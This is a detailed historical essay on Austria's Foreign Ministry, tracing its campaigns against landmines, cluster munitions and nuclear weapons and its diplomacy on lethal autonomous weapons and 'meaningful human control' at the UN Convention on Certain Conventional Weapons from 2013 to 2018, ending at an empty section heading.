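# Austria's Foreign Ministry and the origins of its autonomous weapons diplomacy, 2013 to 2022

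## Austria's record on banning weapons before 2013

An autonomous weapons system, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and Austria is among the governments that have pushed hardest for binding rules. Between 2013 and 2022, its Foreign Ministry moved from voicing concern to leading a coalition of states that wanted such rules. Before that, it had worked for almost twenty years against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. How far that work explains the later choice depends on what Austrian diplomats did in those campaigns and how well the treaties have held up.

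### The ministry and its diplomats

Under the Federal Ministries Act of 1986, Austria's Federal Ministry for European and International Affairs (BMEIA, its German abbreviation) handles foreign affairs unless a matter belongs to another ministry, according to its *Privacy Notice*. Its department for disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation in Vienna works out Austria's positions, and the mission to the United Nations in Geneva argues for them in the talks there.

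Few people have held the senior posts. Alexander Marschik ran the department from 2007 to 2011, according to Diplomatisches Magazin's *H.E. Dr. Alexander Marschik*, and Alexander Kmentt followed him until 2016, according to a European Forum Alpbach biography. Thomas Hajnoczi, Austria's ambassador in Geneva in 2013, had contributed to the text of the landmine treaty in the 1990s, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Austria* profile. Austria's two key officials, Kmentt and Hajnoczi, were already working on a weapons ban when states put autonomous weapons on the Geneva agenda at the end of 2013.

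The foreign minister is responsible for the department's policy, parliament passes the laws that ban weapons at home, and other ministries carry them out. Austria's landmine law, for example, gave the interior ministry the job of destroying stocks, with roles for the defence and justice ministers. Austria also described, in a report to the United Nations, a national committee on the law of war that brings ministries, universities and the Austrian Red Cross together twice a year.

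### Autonomous weapons and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

States disagree about where autonomy begins. Some air-defence batteries can already engage incoming missiles automatically, and few governments want to give them up. Ermert reports in *More speed required in regulating autonomous weapons systems* that the political scientist Frank Sauer argued for rules on functions such as target selection at a Vienna conference in April 2024. Sauer warned that a list of forbidden weapons would wrongly brand systems like the Patriot as killer robots.

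The use of any weapon in war falls under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Fighters must distinguish civilians from combatants, and they may not attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They may not use weapons that cause superfluous injury. Where states have thought these general rules too weak for a particular weapon, they have added a specific ban.

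The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) contains general provisions, and its separate protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. To join, a state must accept at least two protocols. Members can add a new protocol without renegotiating the rest. They meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years, and either meeting can commission expert talks. The 2013 annual meeting set up informal discussions on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), and the 2016 review conference replaced them with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

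CCW states need a mandate to negotiate the text of a treaty, and permission to discuss a subject does not give them one. They grant mandates, like all their decisions, by consensus, which means that no member state objects. One government can therefore block a treaty that all the others want.

Governments also disagree about what the talks should produce. By 2018 the options before the experts were a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion, or no new measures. A binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that places legal obligations on the states that join it, often requiring them to change their criminal law. A political declaration records shared principles that governments promise to follow but are not legally bound by.

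### Blinding lasers and landmines, 1995 to 1997

CCW members have once banned a weapon before armies widely adopted it. In October 1995, at the opening session of a review conference in Vienna, they adopted a protocol on blinding lasers. It forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. Range-finders and other lasers that might blind someone by accident remain legal. A Chinese manufacturer had put a portable blinding laser on the market that year, and American companies were developing others. A few weeks before the conference, the Pentagon had renounced lasers designed to blind, which removed the most likely veto.

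Austria mainly served as host. Sweden had led the push for the ban, and a Swedish ambassador, Johan Molander, presided over the conference. Although the precedent was set in Vienna, the episode is weak evidence of Austrian leadership.

The same conference failed to ban landmines. Velin recalled in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* that its Vienna session dealt mainly with how armies used mines and with technical specifications. By the time the conference ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996, more than 40 states wanted a ban, but the members had only tightened the rules. Maslen and Herby (1998), who both belonged to the Red Cross delegation at the final negotiations, described what followed in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign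 a treaty. Austria circulated a draft within weeks.

Austria stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in October 1994. Under a federal law in force from January 1997, anyone who made, traded, used or possessed them faced up to two years in prison. Sucharipa (1997), in *Letter dated 12 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Austria*, told the United Nations that the country had destroyed its remaining stocks in 1995. But the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention profile and the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* both give the date as 1996 and the number destroyed as about 116,000.

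The Austrian draft borrowed from the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It banned the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of anti-personnel mines, and gave states one year to destroy stocks and five to clear minefields. From 12 to 14 February 1997, Austria hosted 111 governments in Vienna to discuss the draft. Walkling (1997), in *111 States Consider Draft Treaty Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines*, reported that almost all of them wanted longer to destroy stocks. Governments objected most strongly to a scheme that would let a board of experts order an inspection anywhere in a suspected country within 24 hours of a request. Walkling found no delegate in favour of any verification, but Maslen and Herby recalled that governments were divided and that some wanted a full inspection regime.

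The second Austrian draft followed on 14 March. It dropped the word "primarily" from the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The word came from the CCW and created a loophole that the Red Cross and campaigners had asked states to close. The draft also replaced a clause implying that past use had been illegal with a promise never to use the weapon. Maslen and Herby noted that the title and much of the wording survived into the final treaty, and Maresca (2009), in *Expert Meeting on the Convention for the Prohibition of Antipersonnel Mines*, also treated the Austrian text as the treaty's basis.

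Where to negotiate a mine ban remained undecided for months. The United States preferred the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva that also works by consensus. Austria's ambassador Harald Kreid told the Conference on 13 March 1997, "We want a total ban and we want it fast." According to the United Nations' *Austria Wants Immediate Total Ban on Anti-Personnel Mines, Representative Tells Disarmament Conference* (1997), he added that Austria would pursue any track that promised success, but that the Conference could not ponder the matter in its "customary slow-motion fashion". Supporters of a ban negotiated in Oslo instead that September, and 121 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December.

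### Cluster munitions, 2007 and 2008

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area, and many don't explode until someone picks them up. When a CCW review conference in November 2006 could not agree to negotiate a ban, Norway invited willing states to Oslo, where 46 committed to a treaty in February 2007. *Banning Cluster Bombs* (Vicas, 2008) reported that Austria steered the effort with Norway, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. Austria hosted the third major conference of the process in December 2007.

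On the eve of that conference, Foreign Minister Ursula Plassnik announced that parliament was about to ban all cluster munitions in Austria. Disarmament Insight (2007), a blog by disarmament researchers, described the announcement as a boost for a comprehensive treaty when the draft still had three blanks for possible exceptions. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Switzerland and Britain were among the countries with stockpiles that wanted exceptions or a transition period. Wolfgang Petritsch, who headed Austria's Geneva mission, said there was "no viable definition of cluster munitions."

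The law meant giving up artillery shells with cluster bomblets that Austria's army had bought from Israel in 1998 and 1999 for €10.44 million. The purchases had begun within a year of the landmine treaty that Austria drafted. By November 2010 Austria had destroyed 12,672 shells and 798,336 bomblets, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. That source also credits Austria with a vital part in winning agreement on help for victims at the final negotiations in Dublin, where states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008.

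### Nuclear weapons, 2010 to 2017

The same department handled the nuclear campaign and the first talks on autonomous weapons, which ran at the same time. The campaign grew out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members jointly expressed deep concern in 2010 about the humanitarian consequences of any nuclear explosion. Marschik chaired the subsidiary body on disarmament at that year's treaty conference. Three international conferences then gathered evidence on those consequences, in Oslo in 2013 and in Nayarit, Mexico, and Vienna in 2014.

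Kmentt organised and chaired the Vienna meeting of 8 and 9 December 2014. Delegations from 158 states attended, according to Reif's *Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet* (2015), and the United States came for the first time. The chair's summary had to reflect all of them, so Austria issued a separate text in its own name, the Austrian Pledge. Michael Linhart of the ministry presented the pledge, in which the government promised to seek measures to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Campaigners writing in the Peace and Health Blog's *The Austrian Pledge* (2014) had not expected it and took the phrase to mean a ban.

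The pledge bound only Austria, which made it easy to issue and for others to copy. It became the Humanitarian Pledge in May 2015 as more governments endorsed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Third Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons, Vienna 2014*. At that spring's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, over three quarters of all states backed a statement on humanitarian consequences, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2016). The review ended without an agreed document.

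Austria and its partners then moved to the UN General Assembly. Its disarmament committee, the First Committee, decides by majority vote, so the nuclear powers could not block negotiations. The committee approved talks in October 2016, and on 7 July 2017 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. Austria ratified it in 2018.

### The shared method, and what neutrality added

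Diplomats call this approach humanitarian disarmament, and it starts by describing the harm a weapon does to people. Austria (2013) told the members of the cluster munitions treaty that indiscriminate effects and unacceptable humanitarian consequences had led to the ban, and Austrian officials spoke of mines and warheads in much the same terms. Describing weapons this way shifts authority from the generals of large states, who know most about military balance, to surgeons and survivors, who know most about injuries.

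Campaigners and the Red Cross did more than publicize the issue. In 1997 the Red Cross argued directly to the governments in Vienna for a tighter definition of a mine, and it succeeded. The 2007 Vienna conference opened with forums for parliamentarians and campaigners, and one speaker was Soraj Ghulam Habib, a young Afghan who had lost both legs to a cluster bomb.

The states willing to negotiate a ban then set the rules for the talks. At Oslo in 1997, only governments that had endorsed the aim of a total ban could vote, and a two-thirds majority could settle a dispute. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, but failed to persuade the others. Under consensus rules, it could have held up the text until they accepted its exceptions.

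Austria left blocked forums only as a last step, and never entirely. It remained a member of the CCW throughout, and it submitted its nuclear pledge as a working paper to the treaty conference whose slow progress had prompted the pledge.

Neutrality explains less of this record than one might expect. Austria has been neutral under its constitution since 1955 and is not in NATO, but Sucharipa's 1997 letter and the Austrian statements of 2013 on mines and cluster munitions are based on harm to civilians and do not mention neutrality. Other countries' positions did not follow neutrality either. Canada, Norway and Belgium, all NATO members, led efforts to ban landmines or cluster munitions, while neutral Switzerland, and Finland, which was then outside NATO, wanted exceptions for their cluster munitions.

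Neutrality did give Austria room to be strict. NATO governments had to consider whether American mines could cross their territory. Austria had no alliance partner to accommodate, and it maintained that the cluster munitions treaty forbids both transit and foreign stockpiles on a member's soil. This freedom mattered far more on nuclear weapons, because NATO members rely on American warheads for their defence and none has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW*, Kmentt (2021) replied to the objections of both the nuclear powers and the states under their protection.

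### Treaties without the major military powers

The usual objection to all three treaties is that they bind the states that least need restraint. The United States, Russia and India attended the 1997 Vienna landmine meeting only as observers, and they and China have not joined the bans on mines and cluster munitions. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear weapons ban. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. In 2024 the United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, apparently reversing a 1992 export moratorium, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025).

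Defenders reply that a ban can stigmatise a weapon even among states that have not joined it. The Red Cross told the 1997 meeting that no major treaty of humanitarian law had begun with universal support, and that most states had nonetheless observed the old prohibitions on poison gas and expanding bullets. In December 2013 Hajnoczi (2013), in *Statement by Austria*, made the same argument about landmines, saying that a norm had emerged and that the duty to protect civilians applied to all states.

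There is good evidence that the bans have worked among member states. Ninety-four members of the mine ban treaty have together destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no verified use of cluster munitions since 2008 by any party to the treaty banning them. This is partly self-selection, since governments that could do without a weapon were the most likely to sign, but Austria also gave up nearly new shells that its army had wanted. Compliance with the mine ban has been less consistent. In the same 2013 speech, Hajnoczi raised confirmed or alleged mine use by four members: Yemen, Sudan, South Sudan and Turkey.

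The case is weaker for states outside the treaties. The Monitor still lists twelve countries as mine producers, but only four appear to be active. This is consistent with a stigma but does not prove one. However, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which has joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

Fear of a neighbour has also led states to leave weapons bans despite the stigma. Lithuania had never used, made or stockpiled cluster munitions, but it left the treaty banning them in March 2025 because its defence officials had come to see them as necessary after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine ban, which now binds 162 countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

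Unlike the landmine and cluster munitions bans, the blinding lasers protocol was negotiated within the CCW and did not follow widespread casualties. All five permanent members of the Security Council eventually joined it. When the CCW talks on autonomous weapons opened in 2014, Austria therefore had one precedent for negotiating a ban within the CCW and two for negotiating one elsewhere. The nuclear ban treaty added a third precedent for going elsewhere in 2017, while the autonomous weapons talks were still going on.

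## From first statements to a call for a freeze, 2013 to 2017

### Three forums in 2013

States first debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations on 30 May 2013, in the Human Rights Council in Geneva. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. He warned that a repressive government could use such machines against its domestic opponents. He also accepted that they might save lives, even on the enemy's side, if they picked their targets more precisely than soldiers do. Heyns called for a moratorium and for a debate involving both the disarmament and the human rights bodies of the UN.

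Austria was one of 20 states that responded. According to UN Geneva's summary, its delegate called the subject timely but agreed with the European Union that the Council was the wrong place for problems that cut across so many fields. The delegate then turned to the morning's other report, on internally displaced women. Other governments were already taking sides. Pakistan wanted a ban because it thought nobody could restrict the weapons once they existed. Several states endorsed the moratorium, and only Britain opposed both a moratorium and a ban, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013). The campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had launched in London five weeks earlier.

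Austria made two more statements in October, at the UN General Assembly's First Committee in New York. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* (2013) reproduces both. On 15 October the Austrian delegation said that armies were using armed drones more often and that fully autonomous weapons might arrive "in a not too distant future". It asked for "urgent engagement by relevant UN forums". On 30 October it repeated the request and added that drones were "causing far too many collateral civilian deaths".

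Pairing autonomous weapons, which had no victims, with drones let Austria cite people already being killed, as it had with landmines and cluster munitions. But a person flies a drone and decides when it fires, so deaths from drone strikes are weak evidence of what happens when nobody makes that decision. Other governments soon separated the subjects, and Austria lost its most concrete evidence of harm. The United States said in May 2014 that the Geneva talks did not concern remotely operated aircraft, and by April 2015 Russia was reminding delegates that they had agreed to leave drones out.

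Austria's October request was also modest. It wanted to ensure that nobody used the new weapons in ways that broke the rules on distinction and proportionality, which implies that lawful uses might exist. Costa Rica went further that month, proposing national moratoria and talks on an eventual prohibition.

In November Austria supported the CCW's decision to hold four days of informal expert talks the following May. Gandenberger (2013), in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, reported that Austria and Brazil also insisted that other UN bodies, such as the Human Rights Council, should remain free to act. Six months earlier Austria had thought the Council inadequate. The two positions are compatible, because the Council could deal with the right to life even if it could not handle the whole subject. But Austria was now keeping a second forum open.

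### The expert meeting of May 2014

Delegations from 87 countries came to Geneva for the talks of 13 to 16 May 2014. On the first day Austria spoke of a development revolutionising warfare "before our eyes". Wareham (2014), the campaign's coordinator, writes in *Report on Activities* that in the same speech Austria cited serious doubts among lawyers and roboticists that the weapons could ever comply with the laws of war, and asked who would be legally responsible for what they did. Boulanin and Grip, in *Humanitarian arms control*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, add that Austria feared governments would resort to force more readily and that the weapons would spread to irresponsible users.

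The two accounts conflict on whether Austria wanted a definition. Wareham reports that the delegation called the need for common definitions "premature", much as France and the United States did. Boulanin and Grip place Austria with Germany, among those who hoped the meeting would produce a more substantive definition. Wareham quotes only one word, and Boulanin and Grip quote none, so the two accounts are not enough to resolve the conflict. They could both be right if Austria wanted the talks to produce a definition eventually but didn't want to delay them until one was agreed.

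According to *Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017), a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Austria described autonomous weapons as those that, unlike "traditional inert arms", work with less human control or none. Read literally, that description includes air-defence batteries already in service. France proposed a far narrower category, limited to machines with no link to the military chain of command.

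On 16 May Austria spoke first in the closing session and took a much firmer line. It concluded that "not everything that is technically possible should be developed". It said that weapons without meaningful human control violate international humanitarian law, and called on states to freeze their current programmes and start no new ones. Boulanin and Grip, who cite the closing statement, describe the proposal as an interim moratorium on testing and development. Austria presented its legal view as one it already held and shared with several other delegations, so the firmer tone does not necessarily mean that the ministry had changed its policy during the week.

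Egypt and Pakistan, like Austria, wanted development to stop. Egypt had proposed a moratorium on the first day of the meeting, and Pakistan asked for an immediate one on the last day. Both also wanted a ban, but neither account of the meeting records Austria asking for a ban.

Spain and France objected to a moratorium on 13 May, three days before Austria made its proposal. Spain thought one premature until states had agreed what it would cover, and France argued that it would hamper civilian research, which uses the same technology. Boulanin and Grip cite both objections against the Austrian proposal, but given the dates, the two governments were answering the general idea that Heyns had raised the year before.

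Spain's point still applies to the Austrian version, because a defence ministry cannot freeze its autonomous weapons programmes without knowing which ones count, and Austria's description was very broad. On the French objection, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the experts in April 2015 that a ban would not hold back beneficial uses of artificial intelligence. He also thought autonomy was easy to define, because inspectors could examine a weapon's hardware or software and judge whether it left a person in control. Such inspections would require governments to show their weapons code to outsiders, and Russia doubted that states developing the technology would be transparent about it.

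No government at the 2014 meeting admitted to developing fully autonomous weapons, which made a freeze easy to propose but also hard to verify. Israel and the United States, which had the most relevant technology, did not comment on the idea.

### Meaningful human control

Austria's closing statement relied on the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners had invented. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits it to Article 36, a British group named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The group wrote briefing papers on the idea for delegates to the CCW meetings of November 2013 and May 2014. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* says the group urged the experts on the opening day to concentrate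 on control over individual attacks. This focus matters because an officer who sends out a weapon for a month may not have made a decision about any particular strike.

The phrase "meaningful human control" moved attention from the machine to the person, so delegates who could not agree on what autonomy meant could still discuss what a commander must know and do before an attack. Campaigners also saw it as another route to a ban. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, reasoned that a positive duty to maintain control would have the same result as a prohibition. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without such control.

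Governments that liked the phrase attached very different conditions to it. Kayser and Denk's survey shows how far apart they were:

- The Netherlands thought a person exercises enough control by choosing the type of target and deciding to launch, even if nobody can stop the attack afterwards.
- Norway looked for tight limits on where and for how long a weapon operates.
- The Holy See wanted a supervisor able to switch off the autonomous mode at any moment, a fully known environment, and a machine whose behaviour is entirely known, which rules out one that reprograms itself.

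The Harpy is an Israeli drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. The Dutch government classed it as an autonomous weapon and considered such weapons acceptable in principle. Under the Holy See's standard, however, the Harpy would be unacceptable if its operators could not call it off or did not know who was standing near the radar.

Austria set out its views in a paper before the second expert meeting, held from 13 to 17 April 2015. The German chairman, Ambassador Michael Biontino, had invited papers, and five states sent them. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers and other documents submitted to the 2015 CCW Meeting* lists Austria's as *The concept of "meaningful human control"*. None of the other four papers has the concept in its title.

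Austria presented the concept as a test under existing law. In a statement that Kayser and Denk quote, it said the concept should "not be seen as introducing a new legal norm". Any new weapon must already satisfy the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution, the last of which obliges attackers to take care to spare civilians. The argument also depends on a point made by Norway and Switzerland, that many of these rules presuppose a person who weighs the circumstances and makes a judgement. On this reasoning, a weapon that attacks without human control is unlawful even without a new treaty, because nobody makes that judgement.

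France rejected the conclusion, arguing that an attack does not break the law merely because a machine selected the target. Israel argued that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design, program and test the weapon, and that the machine itself would decide nothing.

Austria's argument that existing law already forbids uncontrolled weapons was also better suited to condemning the weapons than to showing that a treaty was necessary. If the weapons were already illegal, a government could ask why it should negotiate another treaty. Britain argued along these lines that national legal reviews were enough. However, it also acknowledged that many states carry out no formal reviews, and Brazil asked in 2015 what would happen if countries applied different standards. A treaty could settle a disputed reading of the law even if it added nothing to the law as Austria understood it.

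### The charge of vagueness

India, Pakistan and the United States all criticised the phrase, but they wanted different things. Pakistan favoured a ban. It told the 2014 meeting that it would not be satisfied with such a vague concept as an alternative, and a year later it said it was confused by the phrase. India called the concept vague in 2014 and said in April 2015 that its doubts had deepened because the phrase's meaning, purpose and implications were still unclear.

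The United States objected that the phrase left out much of what people do when they develop, test and deploy a weapon. It preferred the wording of its 2012 defence policy, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording is no more precise and is easier to satisfy, because it could permit a weapon that nobody supervises at the moment of attack.

Wareham's account of the April 2015 sessions includes no Austrian answer to these criticisms, and does not list Austria among the speakers in the two sessions where these three governments and France made them. Austria came closest to a reply with its claim that the concept only applies existing law. This answers the complaint that campaigners had invented a rule, but leaves open how long a commander may let a weapon search for targets, and over how large an area.

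Article 36 (2015) defended the phrase in those sessions as a way to structure the debate, and denied that it was a framework for building fully autonomous weapons. The phrase did structure the debate. Wareham counted 18 states that expressed interest in the concept during the opening exchange in 2015. Britain found it too subjective and ambiguous in 2016, but by 2017 was calling it a key concept that needed definition. Its vagueness, which critics disliked, probably helped, because governments could endorse the phrase without giving up any weapon they had.

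### Austria and the states that wanted a ban

Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban at the 2014 meeting. Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them in April 2015, and Kayser and Denk counted 19 states calling for a ban by 2017. The Holy See was the only European member of the CCW of the 19.

Austria shared most of their worries. Like Pakistan, it feared that autonomous weapons would lead to an arms race and make it easier to go to war. Like the Holy See, it thought that leaving the decision to kill to a machine was unethical. It differed over the remedy, and some other European states were bolder in these years. Croatia said in 2015 that an international prohibition "should not be something unthinkable", and Germany listed a moratorium or prohibition among its long-term options. Austria stood out for wanting states to halt development while they talked.

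This caution contrasts with the speed of the ministry's landmine draft in 1996 and with its nuclear pledge, which came only seven months after it proposed the freeze. The ministry's experience of banning weapons therefore does not fully explain its approach to autonomous ones. Mines and warheads were familiar and had known effects on the human body, while the CCW experts were still arguing about how to define autonomous weapons. Ecuador and the Holy See cited the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as proof that states could ban a weapon in advance. The Czech Republic considered the two cases quite different because delegates did not yet know what they wanted to regulate or ban.

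### From informal talks to a formal group

At the end of the April 2015 meeting, Austria asked the CCW to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which it said would provide "a more authoritative basis for the work". The informal meetings produced only a report that the chair wrote in a personal capacity. Austria wanted the new group to examine meaningful human control, national weapons reviews and the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision that places people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty covers their case. The clause offered a legal basis for ethical objections, but Greece doubted that the clause could support new binding rules, and the United States had said in 2014 that it did not prohibit any weapon.

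At least a dozen states supported a formal group. The United States said it was flexible, and France would not commit itself. That November the members settled for another informal meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* notes that the mandate now allowed the experts to agree, by consensus, on recommendations for the review conference at the end of 2016. They met from 11 to 15 April 2016, again under Biontino, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

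Austria had called for restraint on weapons programmes in 2014, and it renewed the call in broader terms in 2016. It urged states to refrain from or suspend activities that "risk to prejudge the outcome of the international political discussion on LAWS", in order to avoid what it called undesirable faits accomplis. The new wording covered anything that might pre-empt the talks, and Austria now justified restraint as a way to protect them. The wording was also easier to evade, since a government could claim that its own research prejudged nothing. States with advanced programmes had little incentive to accept it in any case, because talks that run by consensus can go on indefinitely, and a suspension tied to them could become permanent without anyone agreeing to a ban.

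The review conference created the Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016, with the support of every European member. The group's task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" concerning the technology, and it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The CCW planned two sessions for 2017 but cancelled the August one for lack of money. The group first met in November, two and a half years after Austria had requested a formal body. Austria did not call for a ban until 2018.

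## The demand for a treaty, 2018 and 2019

### The ban call of April 2018

The Group of Governmental Experts held its second session in Geneva from 9 to 13 April 2018, with 84 countries taking part. Austria spoke in favour of a ban on the first day. Wareham reports that China, Colombia and Djibouti did the same on the last day, which brought the campaigners' list of states calling for a ban to 26. Austria and several other governments also proposed that the CCW's annual meeting in November adopt a negotiating mandate.

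States on that list could hold different positions. The campaigners included China even though it told them it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production. Human Rights Watch (2018), which welcomed the Austrian speech later the same day, repeated the campaigners' view that a duty of human control and a ban were "two sides of the same coin". However, Wareham also kept a longer list of 32 states that wanted new law of any kind, and six of them, including South Africa, were on that list only. Austria was on both, so the campaigners evidently understood it to be asking for more than rules in general. The Austrian Parliament's human rights committee also recorded in 2020 that Austria had spoken for a ban in April 2018.

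Austria's later texts indicate that it wanted to ban weapons outside human control, not all autonomous weapons. In August 2018 it asked for a treaty to ensure human control. In March 2019 it called human control a prerequisite for autonomous weapons to comply with the law, which implies that some could comply. By 2024 Austria was proposing to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, along with some that target people, and to regulate all the others. The 2024 text may not show exactly what Austrian diplomats meant in 2018, but it is consistent with what they asked for then.

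A treaty that banned uncontrolled weapons would forbid an army from building a machine designed to attack on its own, while a treaty that only required control might allow the machine as long as an operator supervised each attack.

### The proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile

At the August session, Austria, Brazil and Chile asked for the CCW's November meeting to create a group that would negotiate a binding treaty "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions" of autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Their one-sentence request set no deadline and did not use the word "prohibit".

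The critical functions are selecting and attacking targets, so a drone that only navigates by itself would raise no problem under such a treaty. The phrase also gave negotiators a way to avoid the dispute over definitions, because a machine can be highly autonomous in other respects and still leave the choice of target to a person. Before the April session, campaigners had urged delegates to define the weapons by these functions, and Human Rights Watch (2018) supported a mandate in nearly the same words on 29 August.

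Austria and its partners did not settle in their one sentence how much control would count as meaningful. They left open, for example, whether a gunner has meaningful control over an anti-tank artillery system that delegates heard about that year. The gunner chooses only the target area. The warhead holds two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that can scan a circle 200 metres across and pick the vehicle to hit. The munitions strike if they detect a target and otherwise destroy themselves, and nobody can call them off. The system had been in service for fifteen years, and two states had approved it in legal reviews.

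The date of their working paper differs between sources. UNODA's online catalogue lists it as CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.7 and dates it 8 April 2018, the day before the April session opened, but gives the same date to papers that other states submitted in August. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* places the proposal in August, as does the UN report, which lists it as WP.14. Austria had raised the idea of a mandate in April, but the joint text dates from the August session.

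Much of the 2018 proposal's wording dated from 2006. In October of that year Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked the CCW for a mandate on cluster munitions (United Nations, *Proposal for a mandate to negotiate a legally-binding instrument*, 2006). They called for "an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts to negotiate a legally-binding instrument", according to the text reproduced by Human Rights Watch, and the 2018 proposal used the same words. The 2018 title added legal and ethical concerns to the "humanitarian concerns" in the 2006 title. Unlike cluster munitions, autonomous weapons had no record of victims, so their opponents needed other grounds.

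Austria had also worked with both partners before. Chile had formally supported the 2006 request, and it joined Austria and Belgium in sponsoring a resolution on the landmine treaty, *Implementation of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production* (United Nations, 2016). Brazil and Austria were among the lead sponsors of the 2016 resolution that opened the nuclear ban negotiations, according to *Governments submit draft resolution to commence ban treaty negotiations*, a press release by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. These partnerships are the most direct evidence that Austria's earlier campaigns shaped its diplomacy on autonomous weapons, although they explain more about how the ministry proceeded than about why it wanted a treaty.

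### The Franco-German alternative

France and Germany had proposed a political declaration in 2017, in which governments would affirm that humans should make the final decision to use force and should keep control over autonomous weapons. A code of conduct and measures to build confidence between armies could follow, and experts would monitor new technology. For the 2019 mandate, Germany proposed only that the group focus on "exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document".

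In substance, the declaration was close to what Austria wanted. The German delegation insisted in August that the session's conclusions should not imply that autonomous weapons would one day enter service. Some supporters saw a declaration as a step towards a treaty, and a practical advantage was that France, which had rejected new law in April, could sign it.

Acheson (2018), in *New law needed now*, listed Australia, Belgium, Finland, Ireland, Norway, Poland, Spain, Sri Lanka, Sweden and Switzerland as apparent supporters of the proposed declaration. Acheson, who works for the pacifist organisation behind Reaching Critical Will and wanted a treaty, argued that the declaration's backers gained nothing by asking for less than a treaty. If states disagreed too much about definitions to write a treaty, they could not write a declaration either. The United States and Russia could block either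 one under the consensus rule, and in August they opposed both.

Acheson's objection is strong against a declaration within the CCW, but weaker against one that willing states might issue elsewhere, because that would not need the consent of the United States or Russia. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would not need their consent either, and it would at least bind the states that joined.

### The case against negotiating

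In April, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States explicitly rejected negotiations on new law. By the end of August, Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States were resisting most firmly, opposing anything beyond further discussion. Acheson had listed Australia among the declaration's supporters only days earlier, so either its position was unclear or its support was weak.

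The United States and Russia argued that humanitarian law already applied to autonomous weapons and that states should simply comply with it. Ayman Sorour of the organisation Protection replied that recent wars in Syria and Yemen had involved clear violations, including by governments that called existing law sufficient. These violations show that existing law is not enough to restrain those governments, but they might also violate a new treaty.

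Opponents also called a treaty premature. Some delegations said the main obstacle was the lack of working examples and a shared definition, while others thought such weapons already existed. Supporters of a treaty thought waiting for examples would defeat its purpose, which was to act before armies had the weapons. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers supports their view, although its negotiators had a much narrower device to describe.

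The most substantial objection was that autonomy might save lives. The United States submitted a paper in April on the technology's humanitarian benefits. In August Christopher Korpela, a lieutenant colonel who directed the robotics centre at the American military academy, told delegates that if autonomy brought humanitarian benefits and complied with the law, using it would be more ethical than not using it. Delegates also heard about an underwater vessel, then in development, that would compare sonar readings with a ship register and withhold or divert its torpedoes if it recognised a civilian ship. If such a vessel worked reliably, a rule requiring a person to approve every target might lead to some civilian deaths. Austria answered this argument the following March.

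### How the August session ended

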